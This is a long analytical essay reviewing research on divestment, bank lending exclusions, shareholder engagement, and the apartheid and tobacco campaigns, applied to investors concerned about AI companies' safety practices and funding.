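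Becht and colleagues argue that investors reacted to the pledge as a sign of where politics was heading. A respected institution owns few shares, but many investors pay attention to what it does. When it pledges to sell, they may expect stricter regulation or adopt its moral view, and sell their own much larger holdings to buyers who care about neither.

They then looked for the same effect on 25 dates between 2014 and 2021 when posts about fossil fuel divestment spread especially widely on Twitter. Over three days, shares in the American companies that the campaign had named as targets fell by an average of 0.9 percent, a total loss of $87 billion across the 25 dates. Shares in cement makers, airlines and other heavy emitters fell by 0.2 percent, even though the campaign wasn't asking anyone to sell them. Shares in American companies with the highest ratings for managing climate risk did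 not change significantly.

The pattern fits the theory, but other news could have produced some of it. The main test compared each share with a world share index, which doesn't remove the effect of oil prices. If oil prices happened to fall on a few of the 25 dates, the pledges would appear to have hurt oil companies but not companies with good climate records. Climate summits can also produce both pledges and news of regulation in the same week. The results for Ireland depend heavily on how many days are counted. The loss around the 2017 vote is $31 billion over seven days but $11 billion over three.

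In *Economics and Climate Justice Activism*, Hansen and Pollin also tested share prices around divestment events and found that the campaigns hadn't significantly damaged fossil fuel companies economically. Becht and colleagues chose the dates when the campaign got the most attention, so both findings could be right if only a few famous announcements lower share prices, and only slightly.

According to Becht (2025), in *Voice Through Divestment*, a sale lowers prices directly only if it is large and no investors are willing to buy at a slightly lower price. The trustees' $100 million sale would meet neither condition. A pledge might still matter if it came from a parliament that could go on to regulate AI, or from an institution whose judgement other investors trust. Even then, the effect on funding would be modest. If Alphabet's share price had been 0.9 percent lower when it sold $12.4 billion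 of new shares, it would have raised about $110 million less, which is five hours of its capital spending.

### New money for oil and gas

A more direct test of divestment is whether companies raise less money. In *Does the fossil fuel divestment movement impact new oil and gas fundraising?* (2021), Cojoianu, Ascui and colleagues added up loans, bond issues and share issues for oil and gas companies in 33 countries from 2000 to 2015. Loans from groups of banks supplied 64 percent of the money, bonds 26 percent and new shares 10 percent. Oil and gas companies raised less money in countries where more institutions pledged to divest, especially if those countries also had strict environmental policies.

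The pledges may not have caused the drop. In countries where universities and churches turn against oil, oil companies probably also expect stricter rules and plan fewer projects. The campaign began in 2012, so there were only a few years in which it could have had an effect.

Some of the money also seems to have moved abroad. Cojoianu and colleagues find that banks in countries with strict environmental policies provided more finance to oil and gas companies in other countries. Ascui said that the divestment movement was having an effect, but that global finance for oil and gas had still grown by more than 8 percent a year (University of Edinburgh Business School, 2021). If banks in one country became wary of AI data centres, developers could similarly borrow or build in another.

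### Banks that stopped lending to coal

The most convincing evidence that withdrawing money can restrict an industry comes from coal. Between 2014 and 2021, 82 banks published policies limiting their coal business. Green and Vallee (2024) estimate in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* that these banks had previously provided 60 percent of the industry's debt.

The policies varied widely. The Japanese bank MUFG refused to finance only new coal power plants and mountaintop mines. Barclays also ruled out new and expanded mines for power-station coal, and gradually stopped lending to companies that earned much of their revenue from that coal. Green and Vallee scored each policy by the fraction of possible coal deals it would eventually forbid, which gave MUFG 0.14 and Barclays 0.93.

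When different banks served the same coal company in the same year, those with strict coal policies provided less money than the others. The company's need for money was the same, so the difference came from banks cutting off companies rather than companies borrowing less because coal was declining.

Green and Vallee also examined whether companies replaced the lost loans with other funding. Some companies had relied between 2009 and 2013 on banks that later adopted strict policies. Green and Vallee compared them with companies of similar size, and with others in the same country, that had used different banks. Companies one standard deviation more exposed to strict policies issued about 20 percent less debt a year, and the effect was larger for small companies, mining companies and those that did little besides coal. Green and Vallee found no sign that companies formed new relationships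 with banks that had no such policy, or that they sold more shares instead.

The 20 percent figure may overstate the drop in borrowing. Many companies borrow nothing in a given year, and Green and Vallee used a logarithmic measure of debt that treats a drop from some borrowing to none as a very large change. The size of that change depends on whether the amounts are in dollars or millions of dollars. Exposed companies were 3.2 percentage points less likely to borrow at all in a given year, about 5.6 percent below the usual rate. When they did borrow, the amount did not change significantly. The drop in average borrowing could therefore be closer to 6 percent than to 20.

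Five banks also account for 88 percent of the weight in the estimate, so it relies heavily on a few institutions and their customers. Still, exposed companies ended up with less long-term debt and fewer assets, which suggests they did not find the money elsewhere. The later journal version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* also reports limited replacement of lost funding, but it gives a smaller estimate of the emissions avoided.

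Coal executives also noticed that funding had become harder to get. In 2020, Kevin Ball, the chief financial officer of the Australian producer Whitehaven Coal, said the company was well supported by its banks. By 2023, he complained that it was "increasingly difficult being a coal producer to attract external funding".

### Why the coal policies worked and others failed

Other banks have made similar promises with little result. Haushalter, Henry and Iliev (2023) studied earlier bank policies against mountaintop removal, in which miners blast away the top of a mountain to reach the coal. Average lending to companies that mine this way didn't change meaningfully, and neither did the mining. Banks under media pressure were more likely to cut their loans, and Haushalter and colleagues suspect that banks adopted the policies partly to improve their image.

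Green and Vallee also discuss Operation Choke Point, a US Justice Department programme that affected a smaller set of banks. The borrowers these banks dropped replaced all of the money from new lenders. So withdrawing loans seems to reduce a borrower's funding only if the banks keep their promises and enough of them take part that the borrower has few other lenders.

Results differ by type of finance partly because shareholders who sell are easier to replace than a bank that knows its borrower well. Public bonds are probably in between, since thousands of investors can buy them but banks usually have to arrange the sale. Green and Vallee combined loans and bonds, so their results can't show how much harder loans are to replace.

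Coal companies that lost their lenders could in theory have sold new shares to any investor who wanted cheap coal assets, but they didn't, and the reason is unclear. Perhaps their share prices were already so low that existing owners preferred shrinking the business to selling new shares at that price. If so, investors avoiding the shares and lenders refusing loans could reinforce each other, but nobody has tested this.

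### What this means for AI companies that borrow

The big AI companies now borrow heavily, but most are in a different financial position from coal miners. Microsoft still pays for its data centres with its own cash. Alphabet can sell bonds or shares to investors all over the world. If investors had refused to buy 20 percent of the $28.7 billion of notes it sold in the third quarter of 2026, it would have been $5.7 billion short, which is about ten days of its capital spending. If they had refused 6 percent, the shortfall would have equalled about three days. Alphabet could have covered either shortfall by selling more shares or using its savings.

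Data centre developers are a better match. They are smaller, depend on borrowed money, and often finance a single building with a loan that lenders have to study in detail, much as coal plants are financed. Some developers would probably build less if lenders with 60 percent of the market adopted strict policies, but if lenders with only 5 percent did, developers would borrow from the rest.

Getting to 60 percent would be much harder than it was for coal. Coal was a small part of the typical bank's lending, so a bank could give it up cheaply. The Federal Reserve puts banks' exposure to AI at nearly $1 trillion, and lending to data centres is one of their fastest-growing businesses. Banks would also be giving up borrowers whose tenants are often among the most creditworthy companies in the world.

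The policy would also be hard to write. A bank can easily tell whether a borrower plans to build a coal plant, but it can't tell from a data centre's plans whether the chips will train a dangerous model or run a hospital's software, and the tenant may do both. Lenders might do better to attach conditions to the loan, such as requiring any tenant that trains advanced models to pass an outside safety audit. A developer could refuse such a tenant or pass the condition on in the lease. This would resemble the stricter coal policies, which specified the forbidden deals and the date the ban began. A vague promise to lend responsibly would be more like the broad climate commitments some banks made. According to research cited by Green and Vallee, those banks didn't divest any more than others did.

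Time may be the biggest obstacle to restricting loans to AI companies. Banks began adopting coal policies in large numbers after the 2015 Paris climate agreement, and Whitehaven's finance chief was still content five years later. S&P expects the largest AI builders to start recovering their spending by about 2029. If lenders took as long to act on AI as they did on coal, their restrictions would take full effect after those companies had stopped needing the money.

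## Whether companies behave differently after investors sell or engage

Coal companies borrowed less and shrank after their banks stopped lending to them, as campaigners against coal wanted. Investors worried about AI may instead want a company to keep building models but take more care. To learn whether investors can bring about that kind of change, researchers have tracked hundreds or thousands of companies over many years. They mostly measure carbon emissions, which regulators and data providers record every year. Outsiders have no similarly simple measure of how carefully a company develops AI.

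### When dearer money makes a polluter dirtier

Divestment is supposed to hurt a company by raising its cost of capital. Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, ask how a polluter responds to such a rise. They define a company's impact elasticity as the change in its environmental impact caused by a change in its cost of capital, and measure impact as greenhouse gas emissions per million dollars of revenue. A company has a negative impact elasticity if it emits more per dollar of revenue when its cost of capital rises.

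There is good reason to expect this from polluters, because cleaner production usually needs new equipment, which is expensive upfront and pays back slowly. Suppose a cement maker can keep its old kilns, which will earn $8 million a year indefinitely, or switch to cleaner ones, which will earn $5 million next year and 3 percent more every year after that. The value of each plan is next year's income divided by the difference between the cost of capital and the growth rate. At a cost of capital of 8 percent, both plans are worth $100 million. At 9 percent, the old kilns are worth $88.9 million and the cleaner ones only $83.3 million, so the company keeps the old kilns. Something similar happened in late 2023, when the Danish wind developer Ørsted cancelled two large projects in New Jersey and its head of US operations blamed the rising cost of capital.

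Testing this on real companies is difficult because a polluter's share price and its emissions can move together for other reasons. If investors hear that a steelmaker is about to install cleaner furnaces, its shares may rise before its emissions fall, even though cheaper capital didn't lead to the new furnaces. Hartzmark and Shue therefore look at the returns of other companies in the same industry in the 2024 version of their paper. A slump among other steelmakers makes it harder for this one to raise money, but its own furnace plans hardly affect the slump.

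A slump also hurts sales, so they ran three more tests to isolate the effect of financing costs. One used the implied cost of capital, the rate of return at which a company's forecast profits would justify its share price. Another compared heavily indebted companies with less indebted ones hit by the same slump. The third used changes in investors' demand for dividends. When that demand rises, the shares of companies that pay dividends go up for reasons unrelated to how well their factories are running, and those companies can raise money more cheaply.

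The tests covered 2002 to 2020 and gave consistent results. Among the dirtiest fifth of companies, a rise of one percentage point in the implied cost of capital was associated with 6.2 more tonnes of emissions per million dollars of revenue. Companies in serious financial trouble increased theirs by about 40 to 75 tonnes. The cleanest fifth, which included many insurers and banks, barely changed.

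These changes are modest, since an extra 6.2 tonnes is about half of one percent of the roughly 1,300 tonnes these companies emit per million dollars. Falling prices might explain part of the result, because a steelmaker that sells the same amount of steel for less money emits more per dollar without polluting more. Hartzmark and Shue found larger effects after five years than after one, so a brief slump in sales is an unlikely explanation, but a lasting fall in prices is still possible.

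None of these changes in financing costs came specifically from investors with moral objections. Hartzmark and Shue assume that a polluter would respond to divestment as it would to any other rise in financing costs. But unlike a rise in interest rates, divestment could be paired with an offer of cheaper financing if the company reforms. In practice, sustainable funds hardly made such offers. They bought more of a clean company's shares after it cut its emissions by a given percentage, but they didn't reward the dirtiest companies for the same percentage cut.

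Money meant to cut a company's emissions can achieve little if the company already emits little. The insurer Travelers emitted 33,477 tonnes in 2021, while Martin Marietta, which supplies building materials, emitted about 5.1 million. Eliminating Travelers' emissions would save less carbon than a 1 percent cut at Martin Marietta.

### An example with two companies

A higher cost of capital can make a company emit more per dollar of sales but also shrink its sales, so its total emissions could rise or fall. Hartzmark and Shue compare the two effects in an example that Powell (2026) describes in *Does ESG divestment cut emissions?* In the example, a dirty company and a clean one each have $35 billion in annual sales. The dirty company emits 1,309 tonnes per million dollars of sales, or 45.8 million tonnes a year. The clean one emits 5 tonnes per million, or 175,000 tonnes a year. Investors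 then create a gap of one percentage point between the two companies' costs of capital.

The following steps reproduce Hartzmark and Shue's result, although they may have reached it by another route:

- The dirty company emits 5 more tonnes per million dollars of sales, which adds 175,000 tonnes.
- Its sales fall by 0.2 percent, which removes 91,630 tonnes.
- The clean company's sales grow by 0.2 percent, which adds 350 tonnes.

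Total emissions rise by 83,720 tonnes. The dirty company's sales fall so little because the two companies are in different industries, and a builder who needs cement can't use software instead. If investors favour the cleaner of two cement makers, customers can switch easily, so the dirtier one loses more business. Hartzmark and Shue calculate that emissions would then fall by 18,326 tonnes. In the steps above, emissions start to fall once the dirty company loses about 0.38 percent of its sales.

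Both results are tiny. An extra 83,720 tonnes is less than 0.2 percent of what the two companies emit, and that increase requires the cost of capital to rise by a full percentage point. If divestment raises it by only 0.44 basis points, as Berk and van Binsbergen estimate, the increase is about 370 tonnes. Company managers may believe the effect is much larger. A 2023 version of Hartzmark and Shue's paper cites research by Gormsen and others on managers' calls with investors, which found that managers of high-emitting companies thought their cost of capital had risen by 2.6 percentage points relative to clean companies between 2016 and 2021. If they acted on that belief, the increase in the example would be about 218,000 tonnes, still under half a percent of the two companies' emissions.

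Hartzmark and Shue accept that a large enough rise in the cost of capital would shrink a polluting company and eventually close it. Whether divestment backfires therefore depends on whether an investor wants cement to be made more cleanly or wants less of it made. Investors in AI face a similar choice between making models safer and reducing the number built.

### Companies that improved after a few investors sold

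Some companies seem to behave better after investors sell. In *Does Money Talk?*, Gantchev, Giannetti and Li (2022) used a worldwide database of bad news about companies' environmental and social conduct, such as pollution or child labour at a supplier. They classed an investor as "concerned" if the companies in its portfolio had high sustainability ratings over the previous two years.

Concerned investors sold a small amount of stock after bad news. In a quarter with an average amount of bad news, their combined stake fell by 0.17 percentage points, while other investors' holdings didn't change. Share prices fell by about 0.1 percent more than the market's movements would predict. At a company worth $10 billion, these investors would sell $17 million of shares, and the company would lose about $10 million in value. An executive with $20 million of stock would lose about $20,000, which is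 too little to motivate an expensive change such as rebuilding a factory.

Companies with many concerned owners nevertheless improved more than others in the following years. Among companies that paid managers partly in shares, those with one standard deviation more concerned ownership cut their emissions per dollar of revenue by 36.5 percent more than others. Gantchev and colleagues attribute this to the threat of further selling. They argue that investors can dismiss a first scandal as bad luck, but managers fear that many more will sell after a second. Concerned investors also bought back into companies that improved.

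This can be true even if Hartzmark and Shue are right about the effects of a higher cost of capital. A company that reforms in time to prevent a mass sale can still raise money cheaply and pay for cleaner equipment. Once investors have sold, raising money costs more, and the company has a reason to reform only if it thinks they might return. This gives the trustees another reason to announce their conditions in advance, including what would make them buy again.

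The threat of selling is hard to observe. Concerned owners may have complained to managers in private after a scandal, in which case engagement deserves some of the credit. Gantchev and colleagues controlled for large concerned shareholders, who would have been best placed to complain, and most concerned investors held less than 1 percent of a company. But 36.5 percent is a surprisingly large response to fairly routine bad news, and some of the emissions data are a data provider's estimates.

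AI executives usually hold a lot of stock, so they have the motive on which the theory depends. For the theory to apply, they would also have to believe that many other investors share the trustees' concerns. If the remaining owners mostly think AI is safe enough, the company has no reason to treat the trustees' sale as a warning.

A company can also respond to pressure by selling whatever investors object to. Powell describes a study by Duchin, Gao and Xu of 888 deals in which American companies sold 1,105 polluting plants. After the sales, the plants polluted as much as comparable plants that weren't sold. The sellers' environmental ratings rose sharply, and the buyers tended to be companies that faced less scrutiny. An AI company could likewise transfer its military contracts to a partner under less scrutiny, so investors need to track the contracts as well as the company.

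### How often engagement succeeds

Dimson, Karakaş and Li's *Active Ownership* (2015) is the best-known study of engagement. It uses a private database of one large institution's engagement with American companies from 1999 to 2009. According to their summary of the study, the database contains 2,152 sequences of contact with 613 companies, with 1,252 sequences about environmental or social issues and 900 about corporate governance. A 2018 trade-press article, also titled *Active Ownership*, reports that 18 percent of the sequences succeeded, or about 390. A success typically took two or three contacts and a year and a half.

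Companies were more likely to agree to investors' requests if they worried about their reputation and had the capacity to make the change. On environmental and social issues, investors were more successful when they worked together. Share prices rose unusually fast after successful engagements and showed no unusual change after failed ones. In a 2012 draft of the study, the extra return was 4.4 percent in the year after a successful engagement began. Engagement may therefore cost shareholders nothing, but companies with good prospects may also find it easier to agree, which could explain some of the extra return.

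Dimson, Karakaş and Li later studied an international network of long-term shareholders. *Coordinated Engagements* (2026) found that joint campaigns work best when one investor leads and the others support it. Without a leader, each member of a coalition can easily leave the work to the rest. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's summary, the average success rate was 52.7 percent, and having a leader raised it by about 23 to 31 percent. Leaders also did better with companies from their own country. Investors with larger stakes were more likely to lead, so trustees with $90 million spread over four enormous companies would probably do more good by supporting a big American fund than by starting their own campaign.

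These success rates depend heavily on which requests a study includes. A 2018 draft of *Coordinated Engagements*, which covered 964 companies in 63 countries, reported success rates of 42 percent overall, 33 percent for environmental requests and 60 percent for social ones. The gap between 18 percent in one study and 52.7 percent in another is weak evidence of which investors were better at persuading companies, because their requests may have differed in difficulty.

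In 2014, New York City's pension funds began asking dozens of companies to let long-term shareholders put their own candidates for director on the company's ballot. This right makes it easier to replace directors without a full campaign like the one at ExxonMobil in 2021. Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma studied the effects of the city's campaign, and *Influence without Activism* (Kahn, Matsusaka and Shu, 2026) cites their work as evidence that this kind of pressure can change companies' environmental performance. The right would achieve little at Meta, because Mark Zuckerberg would still have enough votes to choose the board. It would be more useful at Microsoft or Amazon, where no founder has a majority of the votes.

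### The selection problem

Investors choose which companies to approach, and they often have a good idea of which ones will agree. Suppose that 30 of 100 companies already plan to publish a report on how they test AI systems. An investor that regularly talks to executives approaches 40 companies, including 24 of those 30. By the end of the year, 24 of the 40 have published a report, compared with 6 of the other 60. The investor can claim a success rate of 60 percent, against 10 percent among the companies it didn't approach, even though its requests changed no company's plans.

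Selection can also make effective engagement look ineffective. If the investor approaches 40 companies that had no intention of publishing and persuades 4 of them, its success rate is 10 percent. Of the other 60 companies, 30 (50 percent) publish as planned. The companies it approached publish at a much lower rate, even though this investor is the only one of the two that changed what any company did.

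The index provider's letter avoided both problems because its recipients were chosen at random. The companies in Dimson and colleagues' study were not, and those most likely to agree, which had a reputation to protect and the capacity to change, were probably also the most likely to have changed without being asked.

Investors often record whether their own requests to companies succeeded, and they have reasons to be generous. In the network that Dimson and colleagues studied, investors who led successful engagements later attracted more money from clients. The requests are often for a report, a policy or a target. A company that publishes its emissions has met a request for disclosure even if it emits more than before. Similarly, an AI company could publish a long account of its safety tests and still release a model that did badly in them. An investor who reports a success should say what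 the company did differently afterwards, and why it wouldn't have done so anyway.

### Keeping the shares compared with selling them

Kahn and colleagues come closest to comparing the two strategies directly. They studied 29 American public pension funds and sorted them by the politics of the people running them, assuming that Democrats care more about carbon emissions than Republicans. They then followed 5,241 power plants, refineries and other sites belonging to 685 listed companies from 2010 to 2021.

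When green funds owned one percentage point more of a company, its sites cut their emissions by about 3 percent more over the next four years. More ownership by the other public pension funds had no such effect.

Green funds might have bought companies that were about to clean up, so Kahn and colleagues looked for changes in ownership that had nothing to do with the companies. An election can change who runs a pension fund without changing what it owns. Funds also try to keep a fixed fraction of their money in shares, so if a fund's property and private equity do well, it has to buy more shares, whatever the companies are doing about carbon. Using ownership predicted from these purchases, Kahn and colleagues again found cuts of 3.3 to 3.6 percent.

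The prediction partly depends on the funds' own choices, because it starts from what each fund held the year before. But the result held up in comparisons of each site with itself over time, so permanent differences between clean and dirty sites can't explain it.

It is less clear how the funds had this effect. Companies with more green owners didn't receive more environmental proposals, and green funds didn't consistently vote against management. An earlier version, *Divestment and Engagement* (2023), credited active engagement, especially persuasion. The 2026 version stresses that managers may try to please their owners without formal pressure. Nearly all the effect came from the three largest funds, two in California and one in New York. These were also the only funds that formally wrote to other shareholders about votes. Private talks therefore probably mattered, and they count as engagement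 even if nobody files a proposal.

At power plants, where Kahn and colleagues could measure output, companies had made these emissions cuts mainly by generating less electricity. Customers still needed the power, so other plants probably supplied it, and total emissions may have fallen by much less than 3 percent or not at all. The same could happen if one AI company slowed down and its customers moved to a rival.

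Kahn and colleagues found no sign that ownership by green investors led to more green patents, or to lower emissions of lead, nickel and three other chemicals that investors rarely mention. Companies seem to respond to what investors talk about. If the trustees ask an AI company only about biological weapons, it probably won't improve its defences against theft in response.

If owners matter in this way, selling to someone who doesn't care could make a company behave worse. Kahn and colleagues draw that conclusion, but they studied ordinary changes in ownership, not public pledges like Ireland's. The trustees' influence as owners would also be very small. Green funds held an average of 0.9 percent of a company, so adding one percentage point would more than double their stake. One percent of a company worth $1 trillion would cost $10 billion, a hundred times what the trustees have invested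 in AI.

Funds that market themselves as responsible have a weaker record. According to Hartzmark and Shue's summary, Heath and co-authors found that these funds bought companies that already had good environmental characteristics, which didn't improve afterwards. Clean companies have little left to improve, so the funds may have chosen the companies they were least able to change.

Some responsible funds do better. Powell describes a study by Lowry, Wang and Wei, who identified funds whose managers would earn noticeably higher fees if the companies they owned rose in value. Analysts from those fund families were 54 percent more likely to raise an environmental or social question on a company's earnings call, doing so on about 10 percent of calls instead of 6.5 percent. After an unexpected shift of money between funds in 2016, companies that these funds favoured cut their on-site emissions,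 while those favoured by other responsible funds didn't. Trustees can't tell from a fund's label which kind it is, so those who hire a manager to engage for them should ask what questions the manager has put to AI companies and what it did when it disliked the answers.

### Whether a squeezed AI developer would cut safety work

Safety work at an AI developer is in some ways like installing a cleaner kiln. Testing, security and delayed releases cost money now, and their main benefit is preventing a disaster that would mostly harm other people. A developer that feared running out of cash before its next funding round might test less and release sooner. In that case, investors who made it more expensive for the developer to raise money would have increased the danger from its models.

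The studies above measured smokestack emissions and company ratings. None examined how AI developers behave when funding is scarce, so applying the findings to them is an untested analogy.

The analogy could even support the opposite conclusion. A polluter's dirty option is usually the one that pays soonest, but an AI developer's most dangerous option may be to train a much more powerful model, which costs billions before it earns anything. Like the cement maker's cleaner kilns, that model becomes less attractive when capital is more expensive, and the company prefers to keep selling the models it already has. Higher capital costs could therefore slow the development of stronger models while making each release less careful. Someone who fears the next generation of AI more than careless releases might accept that trade.

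The outcome depends largely on what the developer would cut first. Firing safety researchers saves little if computing power is the largest cost. Shortening the tests before a release could be more tempting, because each month of testing delays revenue from a model the company has already paid to train.

Ordinary divestment is unlikely to cause such a squeeze at the biggest companies. The polluters in Hartzmark and Shue's study became about half a percent dirtier for each percentage point added to their cost of capital. In the illustrative calculation for AI, the cost of capital rose by 19 basis points if investors with a fifth of all wealth sold, which would imply a change of less than a tenth of a percent. Financial distress had a much larger effect on polluters. Alphabet and Microsoft are nowhere near distress, but a start-up that needs new money every year could be. Before refusing to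 fund such a start-up, investors could ask how long it tested its last model, how many people worked on the tests, and whether either figure fell the last time it ran short of cash.

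## What the apartheid, tobacco and fossil fuel campaigns achieved

Advocates of divestment often say it works by making lawmakers more willing to restrict an industry. Studies of share prices and emissions would mostly miss this effect. The campaigns against apartheid, tobacco and fossil fuels lasted long enough for it to appear. In each, some investors sold their shares while others kept theirs and pressed for change.

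### Churches, universities and the Sullivan Principles

In May 1971, an Episcopal bishop asked General Motors' shareholders to vote for the company to leave South Africa. *Monitoring Multinationals* (Seidman 2003) describes this as the first shareholder proposal of its kind. It got 1.29 percent of the votes. A church proposal at the oil company Mobil in 1973 got about 2 percent.

The bishop's one unexpected supporter was Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister from Philadelphia who was attending his first meeting as a General Motors director. Sullivan gave an impromptu speech about the moral urgency of the issue, and the other directors snubbed him for months.

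Over the next five years, Sullivan came to believe that American companies could do some good by staying. In March 1977 he published the Sullivan Principles, a voluntary code for their South African operations. Companies that signed agreed to desegregate their workplaces, give equal pay for equal work, train black employees and help improve their lives outside work. The code didn't require companies to break South African law, which reserved many skilled jobs for white people, or, at first, to recognise black workers' unions. Sullivan later expanded it to ask companies to let workers join unions and, by 1985, to oppose apartheid publicly.

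The Principles were a form of engagement, but they relied on the threat of selling. In 1976, police fired on protesting students in the township of Soweto, and American students began demanding that their universities sell shares in companies that did business in South Africa. Harvard and others compromised by keeping shares only in companies that could show they were promoting reform. Sullivan's new code was the only available way to identify those companies, and 78 companies were reporting on their compliance before the end of 1977. Seidman thinks no company would have been interested in the code without this pressure. Studies at the time found that a company's grade under the code had little effect on its share price, yet many companies tied their South African managers' bonuses to it. Executives seem to have taken the threat seriously even though divestment would have cost their shareholders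 very little.

The firm that graded the companies, Arthur D. Little, did so poorly. It relied mostly on what companies reported about themselves and never asked their employees about unions. Managers found that donating to black communities was the easiest way to get a better grade, so they paid for classrooms and ambulances and gave less attention to hiring and desegregation. Nobody assessed what the donations achieved, and the total is uncertain. Seidman puts it at more than $15 million by June 1985, while a 1986 Christian Science Monitor article, *US pullouts hurt anti-apartheid groups*, gives $200 million.

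Working conditions improved a little. The share of supervisors who were black, Asian or of mixed ancestry rose from 3 percent in 1977 to 16 percent in 1993. But according to The American Prospect's *Starbucks Solution* (2001), only 5 percent of the signatories' managers in 1984 weren't white. Black and white employees rarely did the same work, so equal pay for equal work made little difference. The code also covered very few people. *One Step--in the Wrong Direction*, by Schmidt, counts about 83,000 employees of all races at the 144 companies that had signed by October 1981.

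Investors who ask AI companies for safety audits could easily repeat the mistake. If the auditor relies on the company's own test results and rewards effort, the company will learn to write longer safety reports rather than make its systems safer.

Sullivan eventually gave up on the approach. In 1985 he gave the South African government two years to end apartheid. On June 3, 1987, three days after the deadline, he called on the nearly 200 American companies still there to leave within nine months, and asked the US government for a full embargo. The Los Angeles Times article *Sullivan Urges U.S. Firms to Quit S. Africa* reports that he still called the Principles a catalyst for change, but said the main pillars of apartheid remained and black people still couldn't vote. A council of 104 chief executives said their companies would keep following the Principles without him, and Sullivan suggested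 that they could.

Sullivan had nearly ideal conditions for engagement, with a seat on a major board, large institutions ready to sell, a written standard and a public deadline. He got companies to change how they ran their own workplaces, but those companies couldn't give black South Africans the vote. The trustees are better placed in this respect, because an AI company controls how it tests its models and when it releases them.

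### Banks, departing companies and the law of 1986

A university that sold its General Motors shares did not change the company's operations in South Africa, where General Motors still owned its factories. When General Motors left the country, it sold the factories to local managers, who went on making cars. People called both sales "divestment", which makes the anti-apartheid campaign's record look simpler than it was.

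More than 100 American companies sold their South African subsidiaries in the eighteen months before Sullivan's announcement. The new owners were sometimes worse employers. Seidman quotes the man in charge of the grading on a local manager who had just raised his company's grade from the lowest to the highest when its American parent sold it. The new owners told the manager to stop running it like a charity. The departures also left black anti-apartheid groups short of money, because American companies had been among their main donors. South Africa's non-racial unions still backed full withdrawal in 1985. They knew their members would lose jobs, but thought weakening the government mattered more.

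Lenders did more immediate damage to South Africa than shareholders did. In 1965, the chairman of Chase Manhattan told shareholders that the bank couldn't be responsible for a country's social affairs. In 1985, with parts of South Africa under a state of emergency, Chase refused to renew its short-term loans there and other banks followed. The government had to freeze repayments on about $14 billion of foreign debt. Campaigners had been pressing the banks for years, but Chase said it was protecting its own money, not trying to change South Africa. Banks could withdraw more easily than shareholders because they could ask for their money back when a short-term loan fell due, while a shareholder who wants to leave must find a buyer.

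In October 1986, Congress passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act over President Reagan's veto. It banned new American investment in South Africa, most new loans, and imports of South African coal, steel and uranium, among other goods. It also required American employers with more than 25 workers there to follow a code much like Sullivan's.

Mobil's case suggests that a law can do much more than a shareholder vote. In 1973, the church proposal won about 2% of the vote. Mobil's chief executive went on to co-chair the council that rejected Sullivan's call to leave South Africa. Later in 1987, Congress ended American companies' tax credit for taxes paid to South Africa. Mobil sold its business there in 1989 and blamed the American tax law.

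Investors who sold shares probably deserve some credit for the 1986 Act. By the late 1980s about 150 colleges and universities and more than 20 states had restricted their South African investments. Each decision forced local officials to take a position on apartheid, which probably helped Congress reach the two-thirds majority it needed in both houses to override the president's veto. But Americans were also watching police violence on the evening news, and protesters had been getting themselves arrested outside the South African embassy in Washington since late 1984, so Congress might have acted even if no one had sold shares.

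The end of apartheid was even less directly connected to anything investors did. Strikes and protests by black South Africans had made the country very hard to govern. The government was also fighting an expensive war in Angola and Namibia, and it lost its best argument for Western support when the Soviet bloc collapsed. The economist Philip Levy argued in *Sanctions on South Africa* (1999) that trade sanctions played a minor part at most. The campaigners' strongest claim is that they helped pass an American law that added to the pressure on a government already in trouble.

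### Harvard and the tobacco companies

Derek Bok, Harvard's president, had refused for a decade to sell shares over South Africa, and at first the university treated tobacco the same way. In July 1988 it wrote to RJR Nabisco and Philip Morris about their marketing. Yoo (1988), in *Harvard Mulls Tobacco Divestment Because of Sales in Third World*, reports that Harvard's treasurer asked how anyone could influence tobacco companies by selling their stock.

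Harvard changed its mind because of the companies' replies. Some companies didn't provide the information it wanted about how they warned smokers in poor countries. Others had decided not to follow the World Health Organization's marketing code, or disputed that smoking caused disease. In September 1989, Harvard decided to sell. According to Harvard University's *Harvard's Investment Policy with Regard to Tobacco* (2024), the university didn't think it could influence the companies' marketing by staying invested, and it didn't want to be associated with products that do substantial and unjustified harm to people's health. Together, these reasons answer the treasurer's objection, because if neither selling nor staying invested will influence a company, the wish to avoid being associated with harm is enough reason to sell.

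The Harvard Crimson reported that Harvard owned almost $60 million of stock in Philip Morris and U.S. Tobacco in June 1989. The university also belonged to a partnership run by the investment firm Kohlberg Kravis Roberts, which had bought RJR Nabisco earlier that year, so Harvard may have kept profiting from cigarettes after selling those shares.

Harvard wanted to make a moral point by selling its tobacco shares, but it did little to publicise the sale. It finished selling in March 1990, and the news came out only in May, in a letter from Bok to three public health students. Lewin (1990), in *Harvard and CUNY Shedding Stocks in Tobacco*, reports that some people credited the disclosure partly to a student campaign, which had run a radio advertisement criticising Bok. The same week, the City University of New York's trustees voted 9 to 2 to sell $3.5 million of tobacco shares. A Philip Morris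 vice president said that shareholders could choose their stocks by any criteria they liked, and asked what he could say about it.

Investors who kept their shares had no more success. In 1990 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, for the first time required tobacco companies to hold votes on shareholder proposals about leaving the business. At Philip Morris, 2.2 percent of votes supported getting out of tobacco by the end of the century, and 3.5 percent supported a study of how its advertising affected teenage smoking, according to The Roanoke Times (1990). In 1994, activists won about 5 percent for their proposals there. The Christian Science Monitor's *Shareholders Push Firms on Social Issues* reports that they would have considered 10 percent a major victory and hoped to wear the managers down by filing proposals year after year.

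Support hasn't grown since. Philip Morris split off its foreign business in 2008 as Philip Morris International. A proposal for the new company to set an end date for selling tobacco got 1.46 percent of the vote, according to the investor network PRI. A 2023 proposal to disclose nicotine levels and begin reducing them got 3.2 percent, according to the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR, 2023).

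Divestment may be part of the reason. The investors most likely to vote for such proposals no longer own the shares, and most of those who remain presumably don't mind owning a cigarette company. If investors who worry about AI sell in large numbers, they may similarly leave the voting to shareholders who don't worry about it.

### What Philip Morris said in private

Philip Morris was much more concerned about divestment than its vice president sounded. Lawsuits later forced tobacco companies to release millions of internal documents, which Nathaniel Wander and Ruth Malone of the University of California, San Francisco, used to reconstruct how Philip Morris responded to investors.

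UCSF's summary of research findings, *Secret tobacco industry documents show Philip Morris worked to preserve financial ties* (2004), reports that the company offered Johns Hopkins and Yale research money and threatened to withdraw it. Philip Morris reminded both universities of its gifts and research grants, and invited them to spend their profits from tobacco shares on research coordinated with an industry body. Yale kept its shares, while Johns Hopkins sold its own, though the company managed to limit the damage.

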